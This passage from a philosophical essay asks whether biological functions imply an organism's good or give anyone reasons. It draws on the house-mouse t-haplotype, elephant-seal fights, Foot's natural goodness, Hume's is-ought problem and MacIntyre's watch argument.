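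Most people would agree about the plant and the vortex. Bedau says that explaining the difference would require a theory of value, and he doesn't offer one. Nguyen leaves open what makes anything good for an organism. Both therefore assume the value that functions depend on. Bedau even allows that people might project value onto plants. In that case they would also project functions, and his view would come close to Searle's. In 1991 Bedau preferred a broader naturalism, on which values are real properties that scientists could investigate.

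Explaining functions by a plant's good also risks circularity, because the plant's good may consist in its parts performing their functions. Bedau replies that one can explain the good in some other way, or accept that the two notions depend on each other and still learn something from the connection. That may be so, but the connection gives someone who doubts that plants have a good no reason to change their mind, since the notion of function here depends on the notion of a good.

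### Whether the good does any explaining

Functions may involve the good without the good's explaining anything. In *Where's the Good in Teleology?* (1992), Bedau distinguishes three grades of involvement. Applied to a heart, they are roughly these:

- Pumping helps blood to circulate, and circulation is good for the animal.
- The heart pumps *because* pumping helps blood to circulate, and circulation is good for the animal.
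- The heart pumps because pumping helps blood to circulate *and this is good for the animal*.

The first grade includes lucky accidents, such as noses holding up glasses. The second requires the effect to explain why the activity occurs, but the effect's goodness is a separate fact. The goodness is part of the explanation only in the third grade.

In the epilogue to the collection *Functions* (2013), Wright revises his theory to deal with the earlier example of a man gripping a live pole. The current keeps flowing because it keeps the man's hand closed, but it does not flow *in order to* keep it closed. Keeping the hand closed is not good for anything, so Wright's "virtue etiology" requires the explanatory consequence to be a virtue.

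A consequence that merely happens to be good is not enough. Suppose the man is hanging over a cliff and would fall to his death if he let go. Keeping his hand closed now benefits him, and the current still flows because it keeps his hand closed. This is Bedau's second grade, but the current still does not flow in order to save the man, because his survival plays no part in explaining why it flows.

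Wright's examples of artefacts meet the stricter requirement. Early motorcycles had only a rear brake. When riders needed more stopping power, the easiest solution was to add a front brake with its own control. Manufacturers kept this arrangement because riders found it easier and safer to control the two brakes independently. This benefit explains why motorcycles still have two controls, even if nobody had it in mind at the beginning. The explanation applies to motorcycles in general, including one that never leaves a museum. Wright traces the value in such cases to the activities for which people use the thing, so it is not mysterious.

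Organisms are harder, because usually nobody uses them for anything. The obvious virtue of a trait is being adaptive, but "adaptive" has two meanings. Biologists often mean that a trait gives its bearers more offspring than the alternatives do. This is a comparison of numbers, such as 1.1 and 1.0, rather than an evaluation, and the flaw that helps crystals to spread is adaptive in this sense too. If this is all a virtue is, virtue etiology adds nothing to the selected effects account. In everyday speech, though, people may call a trait adaptive because it helps an animal to live well. This does evaluate the trait, but it doesn't explain what living well is for a single cell or an oak. Wright says that normativity derives from agency, a view that fits motorcycles and hunting hawks better than oaks.

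The same difficulty affects anyone who defends the third grade of teleology in biology. If an organism's good consists in surviving and reproducing, it helps to explain why traits spread, but Millikan can give the same explanation without the word "good". Crystals also last and multiply, so one would have to explain why this is not good for them. If the good consists in something more, selection would have spread the traits whether or not they promoted it, and the good would explain nothing. Bedau could answer that value may be a natural property, and that describing it in other words does not make it any less real. Post said much the same about temperature. The answer is fair, but it does not explain the difference between cells and crystals.

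### What a self-maintaining system has to do

Some philosophers look for that difference in how organisms keep themselves in existence. The idea that a part's function is what it contributes to the whole goes back at least to the ancient physician Galen, who, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, explained the structure of every part of the body by what it did for the activities of the whole organism. In *What Functions Explain* (2001), Peter McLaughlin connects functions with systems that continually reproduce themselves by replacing their own parts. Matteo Mossio, Cristian Saborido and Alvaro Moreno developed a related view in *An Organizational Account of Biological Functions* (2009). Roughly, they hold that a trait has a function in a system if:

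- it contributes to maintaining the system's organization;
- the system in turn produces and maintains the trait;
- the system consists of different parts that contribute in different ways and depend on one another.

A heart pumps blood to the rest of the body, which in turn feeds and repairs the heart. If the heart stops, both die. On this view, a heart is "supposed to" pump because the system that maintains it would otherwise cease to exist, so the standard comes from what the organism needs now rather than from what happened to its ancestors.

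The earlier pump expels 10 units of water an hour, just as its ancestors did, but water seeps in at 14. If the swelling would eventually burst the cell, the organizational account implies that the pump has to expel 14. The account therefore gives a definite answer where the selection history fitted several descriptions.

Critics object that too many things maintain themselves. Nguyen supposes that the stick would break up if it floated further downstream, so it keeps itself in existence by making a backwash. He also cites John Basl's complaint that Sune Holm's version of the account would include hurricanes and candle flames. These examples count against the simple claim that self-maintenance is sufficient for having functions. Mossio, Saborido and Moreno can answer that the stick does not produce or repair any of its parts. A flame helps keep itself burning, since its heat melts the wax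 and draws in air, but it does not produce different parts with different jobs.

These conditions may distinguish a cell from a flame, but they don't show that anything is good for the cell. A heart has to pump if the body is to survive, just as water has to keep flowing in if the vortex in the bath is to last. The first statement sounds evaluative because people assume that an animal's survival is good for it. McLaughlin accepts this assumption and holds that functions presuppose a system with a good of its own. Abrahams (2019), drawing on McLaughlin's work in the master's thesis *Understanding Biological Teleology from a Naturalistic Perspective*, holds that attributing a function already involves valuing the system that has it. If so, self-maintenance explains what a part has to do, but we still have to assume that doing it is good.

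Marc Artiga and Manolo Martínez doubt that the organizational account is an alternative to etiological theories. They point to traits that do little for the organism that has them but a great deal for its offspring, such as a cow's udder. Producing milk uses up the cow's energy and does not help to maintain her body, so on the organizational account her udder seems to have no function. Defenders can reply that the relevant system includes the cow, her calf and the generations that follow. But then her udder belongs to the system because earlier udders fed her ancestors when they were calves. Artiga and Martínez conclude that any plausible solution turns the account into an etiological theory, with no real advantage over the others.

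They seem to be right about udders. This does not make the account a selected-effects theory, because the history could be the same even if every cow had always had an udder, leaving no variation for selection to act on. But it weakens the claim that the standard comes only from present needs. If the udder's function depends on what earlier udders did, its norm is again a comparison with the past, and Millikan can describe it without mentioning value.

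### Benefit before selection

In *Biological functions are causes, not effects* (2023), the philosopher Miguel García-Valdecasas and the biological anthropologist Terrence Deacon say they think selected-effects theorists have cause and effect the wrong way round. They compare natural selection to a sieve, which lets some traits through but does no physical work. Organisms do the work by staying alive and producing more offspring than can survive. A trait must therefore be doing something useful before selection can preserve it.

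Two of their four objections concern how the theory classifies traits. They argue that it cannot distinguish functional traits from neutral ones that parents reliably pass to offspring, such as the red colour of heart muscle and the many shapes of human ears. They direct this objection at what they call "bare" versions of the theory, which do not require selection *for* an effect. Neander's definition requires such selection, so it excludes redness. They also think it awkward that impacted wisdom teeth would still have a proper function even though they can endanger health. But selected-effects theorists can say that such teeth malfunction.

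They also argue that the theory leads to a regress. If a heart has its function because earlier hearts performed theirs, then the earlier hearts must have got their function from still earlier ones, and so on. Neander's definition does not lead to this regress, because it requires only that earlier items did something, not that doing it was their function. The first pump that expelled water could have done so without having a function.

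That first pump does support one of their claims. It may have saved the cell from bursting before selection had favoured any pumps. If the cell benefited, the benefit did not come from a history of selection. This is a good argument against the view that selection creates the good of organisms. But it does not show that the benefit was already a function, and Garson would say that a new trait may be useful for some time before it has a function.

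García-Valdecasas and Deacon go further and claim that even the idea of a difference in fitness, or reproductive success, presupposes benefit. The crystal example suggests otherwise, since one kind of crystal leaves more fragments than another in a world where nothing benefits.

Their own proposal identifies a function with work that an organism does to resist decay. Organisms constantly lose order and energy, as physical systems tend to do, and must work to make up the loss. This work has a direction and an amount at each moment, much as a moving object has a velocity. If a mammal loses 50 watts of heat, it has to produce 50 watts to stay at the same temperature, and it cools if it produces only 40.

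This explains what the organism is doing without reference to its ancestors. But they treat the maintenance of the organism as a stand-in for its benefit, which they admit is a crude measure. The physics shows that the mammal must produce 50 watts to stay warm, but not that staying warm is good for it. The proposal also needs an account of malfunction. If a heart's function is the work it is currently doing, a stopped heart has no function and so cannot be malfunctioning. They say that a theory of function should be able to identify malfunctions, but leave the details for later.

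### The form of life of a species

Philippa Foot, in *Natural Goodness* (2001), finds the standard in the way an organism's species lives, rather than in its ancestors or in what it needs merely to stay alive. An oak needs deep, sturdy roots to live as oaks do, so an oak with shallow roots is defective. Foot extends this to people and argues that moral virtue is good in a human being in the way that deep roots are good in an oak.

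Her account relies on the work of Michael Thompson, which Moosavi explains in detail in *From Biological Functions to Natural Goodness*. Thompson studies statements like those in field guides, such as "bobcats breed in the spring", which he calls natural-historical judgments. This statement doesn't mean that all or even most bobcats breed then. Similarly, "mice bear several litters" could be true even though most of the camouflaged mice in the earlier example died before they could breed. Thompson thinks that if oaks have sturdy roots and a particular oak lacks them, it follows that something is wrong with that tree.

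This does not work for every general statement of that form. Mosquitoes carry the West Nile virus, but nothing is wrong with a mosquito that doesn't. Thompson therefore requires the statements to fit together into an account of how the species lives, in which some things happen for the sake of others. Peacocks have bright tails to attract mates, so a peacock with a dull tail has a defect. An organism flourishes if it lives as the whole account describes.

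Millikan and Foot agree that the standard is not an average, but they differ on what it is. Millikan thinks the standard for a peacock's tail is what earlier tails did that helped to produce it. Foot thinks it is the part that tails play in a peacock's life, which someone could know without ever having heard of natural selection.

Foot therefore says more than Bedau does about what is good for a plant. But her account of how a species lives already includes what its parts are for, since that is how it excludes the mosquito's virus. If flourishing then explains what the parts are for, the explanation is circular. Foot can partly avoid this because she takes the ends of plant and animal life to be self-maintenance and reproduction, with the form of life determining how a given species pursues them. She assumes that achieving these ends is good without explaining why, much as the organizational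 account does.

Critics such as William FitzPatrick and Jay Odenbaugh argue that functions based on flourishing have no place in biology. The usual reply is that people cannot think of something as alive without thinking of it in Thompson's way. Moosavi finds this insufficient, because science often corrects ordinary ways of thinking. For example, many people intuitively believe that an object needs a continuous push to keep moving, but physicists have shown that it does not.

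Moosavi's own defence is that biologists ascribe organizational functions, and that doing so presupposes an idea of what it is for the organism to live well. This argument has some force. A gardener can keep an oak alive in a small pot for decades by trimming its roots and watering it. The tree maintains itself, but it doesn't live as oaks do, and persistence alone gives no standard by which it falls short. Yet a biologist could describe how oaks usually grow in a forest, and what their roots do for them there, without judging that the potted tree is worse off, since deep roots would not help it in the pot.

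Foot's account may also depend on history more than it seems to. A tree that does not look or grow like an oak can still be a defective oak, and the most natural explanation is that it came from an acorn. Its ancestry then determines which form of life supplies the standard, but not what is good about that life. Eve, the first artificial cell, has no ancestry and belongs to no species with a way of life to describe. If her metabolizer works badly, Foot would have to say which form of life it fails to fit. The case is easier for Bedau, who can say that the failure is bad for Eve if he is right to assume that she has a good.

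## When a selected effect harms its bearer

Natural selection seems to keep traits that help organisms and discard traits that harm them. If it always did, a trait's selected function would at least be a reliable guide to what is good for its bearer, even if the theory of selected effects defines functions without reference to anyone's good. We can test this by looking for traits that do exactly what selection favoured them for but leave their bearers no better off, or worse off.

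### A polar bear at the equator

A polar bear's fur has the function of retaining heat. Burelli points out that it still has this function at the equator, where the bear dies of heat stroke. Unlike the healthy eye in a dark cave, which failed to perform its function, the fur performs its function and the bear dies as a result.

In Burelli's opposite case, a polar bear has a mutation that gives it many extra sweat glands. Cubs with this mutation die in the Arctic, but if someone moves one to the equator in time, the glands help it live and breed. On a historical theory, the glands don't yet have the function of cooling the bear, because selection has not favoured them for doing so. If the bear's descendants inherit the glands and the condition spreads, later glands will have that function, although the first bear gets the same relief from its own.

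Burelli also mentions the heart of a mule. Hearts acquired the function of pumping because pumping contributed to reproduction. Mules are sterile, so a mule's heart cannot make that contribution, but pumping is still its function. Here the function is also good for the animal, since the mule would die without a heartbeat.

These cases show that a function requires neither present benefit nor present reproduction. They do not refute the more careful claim that a selected effect must once have been good for the organisms in which selection favoured it. Warm fur was good for Arctic bears, and pumping blood was good for the mule's horse and donkey ancestors. A counterexample to this claim would have to be a trait that spread without benefiting the ancestors that had it.

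### How a gene can spread while its carriers do worse

An animal normally passes each of its two copies of a chromosome to about half of its offspring. Some genetic variants raise their own rate of transmission above half, and according to *Novel patterns of expression and recruitment of new genes on the t-haplotype*, such a variant will spread even if it reduces the organism's fitness. The best-known example is the t-haplotype of the house mouse, a large block of genes on chromosome 17 that mice inherit as a single unit.

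A male with one copy of the t-haplotype makes equal numbers of sperm with and without it. But the t-haplotype works like a poison with its own antidote. As *Bypassing Mendel's First Law* explains, the sperm without it swim vigorously without making progress, which gives the others an advantage in reaching the egg. In the laboratory crosses described in *Mate choice for genetic compatibility in the house mouse*, carrier males mated with ordinary females passed the t-haplotype to 89.7% of 175 offspring. Carrier females mated with ordinary males passed it to 51.8% of 203, which is consistent with the 50% expected by chance.

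Many versions of the t-haplotype also carry a lethal mutation, and an embryo that inherits such a version from both parents dies in the womb.

One can work out what happens from these facts. Suppose that mice mate at random, that male carriers pass on the t-haplotype 90% of the time and females 50%, and that carriers are otherwise as healthy and fertile as other mice. Let *H* be the share of adults that are carriers. The t-haplotype is then in 0.9*H* of the successful sperm and 0.5*H* of the eggs, so:

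- the share of embryos that get it from both parents, and die, is 0.9*H* × 0.5*H* = 0.45*H*²;
- the share that get it from exactly one parent is 0.9*H*(1 − 0.5*H*) + 0.5*H*(1 − 0.9*H*) = 1.4*H* − 0.9*H*².

Dividing the surviving carriers by all the survivors gives the next generation's share:

*H*′ = (1.4*H* − 0.9*H*²) / (1 − 0.45*H*²).

If 1% of the mice are carriers at the start, the share rises to about 20% after ten generations and about 60% after twenty. It levels off at two-thirds.

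Carriers leave fewer surviving young than other mice throughout the t-haplotype's spread. When they make up 20% of the population, a carrier has a one in five chance of mating with another carrier, and such a pair loses 45% of its embryos. Carriers therefore lose 9% of their embryos on average, while other mice lose none. Yet the carriers' share rises to about 25% in the next generation. When carriers make up two-thirds of the population, they lose 30% of their embryos and so leave seven surviving young for every ten that other mice leave, but the t-haplotype's frequency stays constant.

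The t-haplotype spreads even though its carriers leave fewer offspring, because more than the usual half of those offspring inherit it. The water pumps in the earlier example, by contrast, spread because cells with pumps left more offspring.

Real male carriers also seem to be less fertile. *Polyandry and the Decrease of a Selfish Genetic Element* (Manser, Lindholm and colleagues, 2011) cites earlier studies that put the reduction at about 20%. Take 100 carriers, half of each sex, in a large population where the t-haplotype is still rare and ordinary mice leave two surviving young each. The 50 males leave 80 young and pass the t-haplotype to 72 of them. The 50 females leave 100 and pass it to 50, so the next generation has 122 carriers. A gene that reduced male fertility by the same amount but passed to only half of the young would have reached 40 of the males' young, for a total of 90 carriers.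 By the same arithmetic, the t-haplotype could cut male fertility by as much as 44% and still spread when rare.

### What the arithmetic leaves out

The t-haplotype is much rarer in the wild than this model predicts. At the two-thirds level, it would be on a third of all copies of chromosome 17, but field studies usually find it on 5% to 15%. Manser and colleagues followed a free-living population in a barn near Zurich for five and a half years, sampling 2,177 pups. The t-haplotype was on 24% of copies among the first 50 adults, but this share fell to about 4.5% by the end.

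Their explanation is that females often mate with more than one male. About 30% of the litters in the barn had more than one father, and sperm from carriers seem to compete badly with sperm from ordinary males. In a laboratory experiment, carrier males fathered only 19% of the pups in litters they shared with an ordinary male, though there were just four such litters. Simulations with frequent multiple mating fitted the decline in the barn much better than the simple model.

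Female carriers in the barn lived longer than other females, which complicates the claim that carriers do worse. However, earlier studies disagree about whether the t-haplotype helps or harms survival, and the researchers could not follow mice that left the barn. The disabling of rival sperm can't explain the females' longer lives, because females have no sperm. That effect gives the t-haplotype its advantage in transmission, but it still does not benefit the mice that carry it.

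### What the t-haplotype is supposed to do

Each t-haplotype is a copy of earlier ones and exists largely because they disabled rival sperm. On Millikan's theory, disabling rival sperm is therefore its proper function. If a mutation knocks out the poison, so that a male passes his t-haplotype to only half his offspring, the t-haplotype malfunctions, because it does not disable the half of his sperm that it is supposed to disable.

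Success does not seem to be good for anyone. It does not help the father, who probably has fewer offspring, or the embryos that die because they inherited two copies. Nor is it good for the t-haplotype, since nothing can go well or badly for a stretch of DNA. "Good for the gene" here only means that there will be more copies of it, which was equally true of the flaw that spread among Bedau's lifeless crystals. One could dismiss the crystals because they were imaginary, but the t-haplotype is real, and house mice have probably carried it for more than a million years.

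On Neander's 1991 definition, the t-haplotype has an effect that explains its spread but no function. The definition requires that earlier items contributed to the inclusive fitness of the organism's ancestors, and disabling a male's own sperm did not. Her definition may be closer to how physiologists talk, since they study how bodies work and treat the t-haplotype as interfering with that work. But it does not tie functions to anyone's good, because inclusive fitness is a count of offspring and relatives, and a trait can raise that count while making its bearer's life shorter or more painful.

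The function of the t-haplotype also conflicts with that of sperm tails. Selection favoured the tails for swimming towards the egg, but in a carrier the t-haplotype fulfils its own function by stopping half of them from doing so. The tails and the t-haplotype can be "supposed to" do these incompatible things without contradiction if each "supposed to" describes a different ancestry. Selection history does not rank the two functions, and judging which would be better to fulfil requires considering what happens to the mouse.

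### Fights that selection favours

Some selected behaviours harm their bearers without involving cheating genes. Moosavi's *Neo-Aristotelian Naturalism and the Evolutionary Objection* discusses an example from William FitzPatrick's book on teleology (2000). Male elephant seals fight for exclusive control of females and are sometimes injured or killed. Winners father many pups, so the tendency to fight spreads.

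Suppose that ten males fight. One wins and fathers 40 pups, while the other nine father none and three of those nine die of their wounds. Ten other males avoid fights, stay healthy and father one pup each. Fighters average four pups and the others one, so selection favours fighting, although nine in ten fighters gain nothing from it and three in ten die.

Other behaviour harms animals of the same species. Manser and colleagues mention that a female mouse living in a dominant male's territory may have to mate with him or risk infanticide. Suppose selection favoured killing pups because males that did it fathered the next litter sooner. The killing would then have a function, and performing that function well would help the male reproduce. It would be very bad for the pups, some of which would be males that had inherited the same disposition.

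FitzPatrick thinks such cases follow from how selection works. He sets out the general argument in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Biology and Appeals to Natural Teleology in Ethics*. It goes roughly like this:

1. A trait's function is more than a useful effect, since useful effects can be accidents.
2. The only way to draw this line without being arbitrary is to ask which effects figured in the trait's selection.
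3. Selection favours a trait when it spreads copies of the genes behind it better than rival traits spread theirs.
4. This often favours traits that are good for the organism, and often does not. Even when it does, the organism's welfare matters only because it helps to spread the genes.
5. The end that all of an organism's functional traits serve is therefore, roughly, passing on its genes at least as well as its rivals do, and not flourishing.

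FitzPatrick adds that if a benevolent designer had made living things with their good in mind, their functions might have been aimed at their flourishing, as the parts of a well-designed chair are aimed at comfort.

The second step is open to challenge. Moosavi reports that Micah Lott, defending Foot, separates functions from lucky accidents by asking what plays a part in the characteristic life of the species, without referring to selection. Moosavi also observes that the seals are a weaker case against Foot than against someone who cares about welfare in the ordinary sense. Fighting over females may be part of how male elephant seals live, in which case a seal that dies of its wounds has not obviously failed to flourish in Foot's sense. The drawback of this defense is that the seal, or anyone who cared about it, might not want it to flourish in that sense.

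The fifth step may also claim too much. A heart is for pumping blood, and it is unclear why the spread of genes should count as its "ultimate" end rather than just the reason selection favoured pumping. But the third and fourth steps are enough to address whether selected functions track an organism's good. If selection responds to welfare only when welfare affects the spread of genes, any match between an organism's selected functions and its good depends on circumstances.

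### Odenbaugh's dilemma

Jay Odenbaugh uses this mismatch to argue against basing ethics on natural goodness, the kind that Foot finds in an oak's deep roots. In a passage that Moosavi quotes, he calls the etiological account "the only good theory we have of normative natural functions". If Foot's followers accept that theory, they have to count whatever selection favoured people for as naturally good. If they reject it, Odenbaugh thinks they give up naturalism for a form of vitalism, the doctrine that living things contain something physics and chemistry can't explain.

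Critics point to many unpleasant candidates for human functions. According to Moosavi, Scott Woodcock appeals to models of cooperation in which the best protection against free-riders involves prejudice against outsiders. Chrisoula Andreou points out that sociobiologists look for functions in sex-selective infanticide by mothers as well as in maternal love. If prejudice did spread because it protected against free-riders, a person without any would lack something that human beings are supposed to have, and on the combined theory she would be defective.

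Other scholars dispute some of the research that such critics cite. Moosavi doesn't think this helps Foot's followers much, because people believe justice is valuable whether or not biologists find it adaptive. This seems right, since if better data showed that prejudice against outsiders had no selected function, that would not be part of why it is wrong, and finding that it had one would not excuse it.

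The other half of the dilemma is weaker, because someone can deny that flourishing reduces to selection history without believing in a vital force, just as one can deny that the rules of chess reduce to the history of chess. Moosavi thinks the real issue is whether there is such a thing as an oak's flourishing, independent of how people think about it. Odenbaugh has shown that selected effects cannot serve as the functions Foot needs, but this is a problem for her only if nothing else can.

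None of this affects Millikan, who can accept that prejudice might have a function just as she can accept that the t-haplotype has one.

### Two replies

A defender of the evaluative view can answer, as Burelli does, that functional goodness never had anything to do with benefit. He says that Wright wanted to explain what makes an effect a function without referring to the organism's welfare, and that later theorists who added norms also left welfare out. On this view, the polar bear's fur is excellent even though its excellence kills the bear.

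The reply is consistent, and it makes the t-haplotype the example that Burelli's argument lacked, because nobody's good or wants can explain why disabling sperm should count as success. If one t-haplotype got into 99% of a male's offspring and another into only 70%, Burelli would have to say that the first is better. As with the crystals, it is hard to see what calling it better adds to the fact that it does more of what made its ancestors spread.

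The other reply is that selected effects usually benefit their bearers, as pumping, digesting and seeing do. Genes that spread at their bearers' expense are exceptions, and even the t-haplotype occurs in only a minority of mice. *The evolutionary genomics of meiotic drive* puts the share of carriers between zero and about 30%, depending on the population. FitzPatrick concedes that selection will often favour what is good for the organism.

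The reason for this limits what the reply can establish. A gene with fair transmission gets into half of its bearer's offspring whatever it does, so it can usually leave more copies only if its bearer, or the bearer's relatives, have more offspring. An animal generally has to stay alive and fairly healthy to do that. So functions tend to aid reproduction, and reproduction tends to go with health. The t-haplotype is an exception to the first tendency, and the fighting seals are an exception to the second.

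The fact that an organ was selected for some effect is therefore good evidence that the effect benefits the animal, but being selected for and being beneficial are different properties. A defender of the link between function and benefit could claim more narrowly that a trait benefits its bearer in the conditions where selection favoured it. This is true of the polar bear's fur, which is good for the bear in the Arctic. It is false of the t-haplotype, because disabling rival sperm was no better for the mice in which the t-haplotype first spread than it is for mice now.

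### Which norms are left

The descriptive standard still applies in all these cases. The bear's fur meets it at the equator, and a t-haplotype without a working poison falls short of it, regardless of how the bear or the mouse fares.

Something that harms its bearer can still be good of its kind, but only in the sense that a burglar can be good at burglary. Calling a t-haplotype good at what t-haplotypes do doesn't imply that the world, or any mouse in it, is better off.

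We cannot infer that a trait is good for its bearer just because it has a function. Hearts and eyes often are good for the animals that have them, because pumping and seeing help animals to live, but this conclusion rests on what the animal needs, and its ancestry is at most evidence of that. We also cannot infer from a trait's function that the bearer's good gives us a reason to preserve the trait or help it work. A keeper who wanted to save a polar bear dying of heat at the equator would have reason to shave off its fur, even though the fur's function is to keep the bear warm.

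## Whether a functional standard gives anyone a reason

The keeper has good reason to shave the polar bear, but the fur's function might still give her a slight reason not to, which the bear's life easily outweighs. Her case therefore does not show that functions give no reasons. People say that a heart ought to pump, and they also use "ought" for what a person has reason to do. If functions give people reasons, those reasons either follow from the facts about selection alone or depend on a further premise.

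### From "is" to "ought"

In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), David Hume complained that writers on morality move suddenly from saying what is the case to saying what ought to be. It seemed to him "altogether inconceivable" how they could deduce the second from the first. Many philosophers credit him with Hume's Law, the principle that no "ought" follows from premises that contain only "is".

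Turp (2011), in *Naturalism and the Problem of Normativity*, points out that the principle holds in the traditional logic Hume knew, but for a trivial reason. In that logic a conclusion can contain only terms found in the premises, so one cannot derive "ought" from "is" any more than "almond" from "avocado". Turp doubts that Hume meant only this, since Hume expected his remark to overthrow the popular systems of morality. By the same rule, premises about a heart's ancestry cannot lead to a conclusion containing the word "function" unless a definition such as Neander's connects the two. As far as logic goes, another definition could connect ancestry with "ought".

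In modern logic, a conclusion can contain words that the premises lack, because any statement entails that either it or some other statement is true. Arthur Prior used this rule against Hume's Law in 1960. Applied to hearts, his argument starts from the fact that past hearts pumped blood and infers that either past hearts pumped blood or a surgeon ought to repair this heart. *A neglected reply to Prior's dilemma* (Beall 2011) sets out the resulting difficulty. If the either-or statement counts as an "ought" statement, we have deduced an "ought" from an "is". If it counts as factual, then it and a second factual premise, that past hearts did *not* pump blood, together entail that a surgeon ought to repair this heart.

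Neither argument would help a surgeon decide what to do. The first would still be valid if we replaced "repair" with "destroy". Charles Pigden uses this point to explain why such a conclusion is not really a moral one, in his 2025 review of Gillian Russell's *Barriers to Entailment* for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. The second argument has a false premise, that past hearts did not pump. Even if that premise were true, the either-or statement could be true only if the surgeon ought to repair the heart, so we would already have to know that the surgeon ought to repair it.

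Another of Prior's examples looks more promising, because it is about what someone ought to do because of what he is. From "he is a sea-captain", it follows that he ought to do whatever a sea-captain ought to do. Alasdair MacIntyre, in *After Virtue* (1981), took this to show that an "is" can sometimes entail an "ought". The inference is valid, but so is the inference that he has read whatever every sea-captain has read. The conclusion does not specify anything he ought to do. To deduce that he ought to be the last to leave a sinking ship, we need the premise that sea-captains ought to be the last to leave, which contains the "ought".

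*MacIntyre on the Is-Ought Problem* (2015), a blog post that defends the example, says that the responsibilities are part of the concept of a sea-captain. When a reader objected that this makes the inference a tautology, the blogger replied that every valid deduction draws out what its premises already contain. This is true, but it means that the "ought" was already in the premises. Similarly, a heart ought to do whatever hearts ought to do. If we add that hearts ought to pump, it follows that this heart ought to pump, but only in the sense of "ought" used in the added premise. If that premise is only a report of what past hearts did that helped produce later ones, the conclusion is no more than that either.

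### MacIntyre's watch

MacIntyre also gave an argument that does not depend on a trick of grammar. If a watch is "grossly inaccurate" and too heavy to carry comfortably, he argued, it follows that it is a bad watch. Likewise, if a man gets a better yield per acre than any other farmer in the district, renews his soil effectively and wins prizes for his dairy herd, it follows that he is a good farmer. He thought these inferences valid because "watch" and "farmer" are functional concepts, which we define by the purpose that a watch or a farmer characteristically serves.

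Spelled out, the argument about accuracy goes roughly like this:

1. This watch loses twenty minutes a day.
2. Watches are for telling the time.
3. A watch that loses twenty minutes a day does not do what watches are for.
4. A thing that does not do what its kind is for is a bad thing of its kind.
5. This is therefore a bad watch.

The word "bad" first appears in the fourth step. If "bad" just means failing to do what the kind is for, this step is true by definition and the conclusion adds nothing to the first three. If it means anything more, the fourth step is itself an evaluation. MacIntyre's premise about the watch's weight introduces a value more obviously, because comfort matters to the person who carries the watch and has nothing to do with telling the time.

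Vallicella, in *After MacIntyre*, also accuses MacIntyre of reaching an evaluative conclusion only by putting the evaluation into the premises. He adds that accuracy cannot be part of what it is to be a watch, since an inaccurate watch would then not be a watch and nobody could repair one. This second objection seems to fail, because watches can be defined by what they are for even if some watches don't do it, just as a diseased heart is still a heart. The first objection is harder to answer. MacIntyre could say that the premise is both factual and evaluative, but Vallicella replies that it is then not purely factual. Vallicella concedes that an Aristotelian may reject the sharp division between fact and value that this reply assumes, and he thinks the two sides end in a standoff.

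Even if MacIntyre is right that the watch is a bad one, it doesn't follow that anyone ought to do anything about it. A woman who keeps her grandfather's watch in a drawer because it was his has no reason to get it mended. If she needs to catch trains, she has a reason to mend it or buy another, but that reason comes from her need to know the time, and she would have the same reason to replace a working sundial. Geach had already observed that calling a thing a good A influences only people who want an A.

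MacIntyre needed more than this for ethics, and he found it in social roles. In the tradition he wanted to revive, to be a man is to fill roles such as family member, citizen and soldier, each with its own purpose. "Good man" then works like "good watch". He traced this use of "man" to forms of social life and denied that it originated in Aristotle's biology. So whatever authority a parent's role has over a parent, he did not derive it from selection.

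### Jacob on what a heart ought to do

Neander refers readers to Pierre Jacob on whether an "ought" follows from a function statement alone. In *Is meaning intrinsically normative?* (2001), Jacob seems at first to think it does. He accepts the selected-effects theory and holds that a heart that fails to pump blood is not doing what it ought to do.

His main subject is the meaning of words and thoughts. The French word "chien" means dog, and it is a mistake to apply it to a sheep. Paul Horwich had argued that this meaning is an ordinary fact, and that any "ought" depends on what speakers want. On his view, you ought to apply "chien" only to dogs if you want French speakers to understand you. Jacob explains this position with a comparison from Fred Dretske. We can describe killing without mentioning any norm, although someone who kills intentionally and without excuse ought to face punishment.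 But there would be no murders without legal or moral norms. Horwich's view makes meaning resemble killing, because we can describe what a word means without saying how anyone ought to use it.

Jacob finds this plausible for words, which people use on purpose, but not for thoughts. A man who hears barking in the street thinks of a dog whether he wants to or not. His concept of a dog would apply correctly only to dogs even if he preferred false beliefs. Jacob concludes that the norms of thought do not depend on anyone's wants, and he believes they come from biological functions.

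A critic may object that a norm must be something a person can see as a reason for action and still not act on. The norms Jacob has in mind fail this test, because nobody can knowingly disobey them. Jacob answers with the example of an adding device. Given two numbers, there is a third that it ought to produce, although it has no wants and cannot inspect the rule. If that norm seems to come from the device's human designer, the heart is an example without a designer. Jacob claims only to have shown that the idea of such a norm is coherent.

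His defence succeeds by separating the heart's "ought" from anything that could guide a person. "This heart ought to pump" is about the heart, which cannot act on it. A surgeon can act, but needs another premise, perhaps that people ought to make organs do what the organs ought to do. That premise is false of a diseased heart lying in a dish after a transplant. Nothing counts against making it pump again, so nothing would outweigh even a slight reason that came from its function. Yet nobody seems to have any reason to make it pump. Neander and Jacob can therefore both be right, because the heart's function implies an "ought" about the heart but not one about the surgeon.

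On the selected-effects theory, malfunction is like killing in Jacob's comparison, because we can say what it is by describing ancestors and present capacities. Malfunction often affects what people ought to do, but whether it does, and in which direction, depends on the circumstances.

### Rules that apply without giving reasons

An "ought" can apply to people without giving them a reason to act. Philippa Foot argued this in *Morality as a System of Hypothetical Imperatives* (1972), long before *Natural Goodness*. Her example is an old rule of etiquette that one should answer a third-person invitation in the third person. The rule applies even to a guest who thinks it silly and doesn't care about it, but he may have no reason to follow it. Foot suspected that the same was true of moral rules, which most of her readers found harder to accept.

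Later writers gave the distinction names. Derek Parfit, in *On What Matters* (2011), separated a conception of normativity that involves rules from one that involves reasons. Tristram McPherson, in *Against Quietist Normative Realism* (2011), called any standard that one can meet or miss "formally" normative, and kept "robustly" normative for standards with real authority over what to do. The rules of chess are the usual example of a merely formal standard. A father playing with his four-year-old lets her move a bishop straight up the board because she is enjoying herself. The move breaks the rules, but it would be strange to say that he has a reason to stop her and that her enjoyment outweighs it. In a tournament he would have a reason to object, because he and his opponent have agreed to compete under the rules.

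Turp also uses chess to develop his own theory, which associates what is right with the conditions necessary for engaging in valuable activity. On that theory too, a rule can matter only if it has some connection with a valuable activity. But selection can produce mechanisms whose activity has no value for anyone, such as the one by which the t-haplotype disables a male's sperm.

Functional standards are at best like the rules of chess in this respect. They apply regardless of what anyone wants, but Foot's example of the guest shows that applying in this way is not enough to give a standard authority. Functional standards are also further removed from action than etiquette is. A rule about invitations at least specifies which replies are correct, whereas the function of a heart specifies only what the heart is to do. Burelli's good assassin meets the standard for assassins, but this gives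 nobody a reason to become one.

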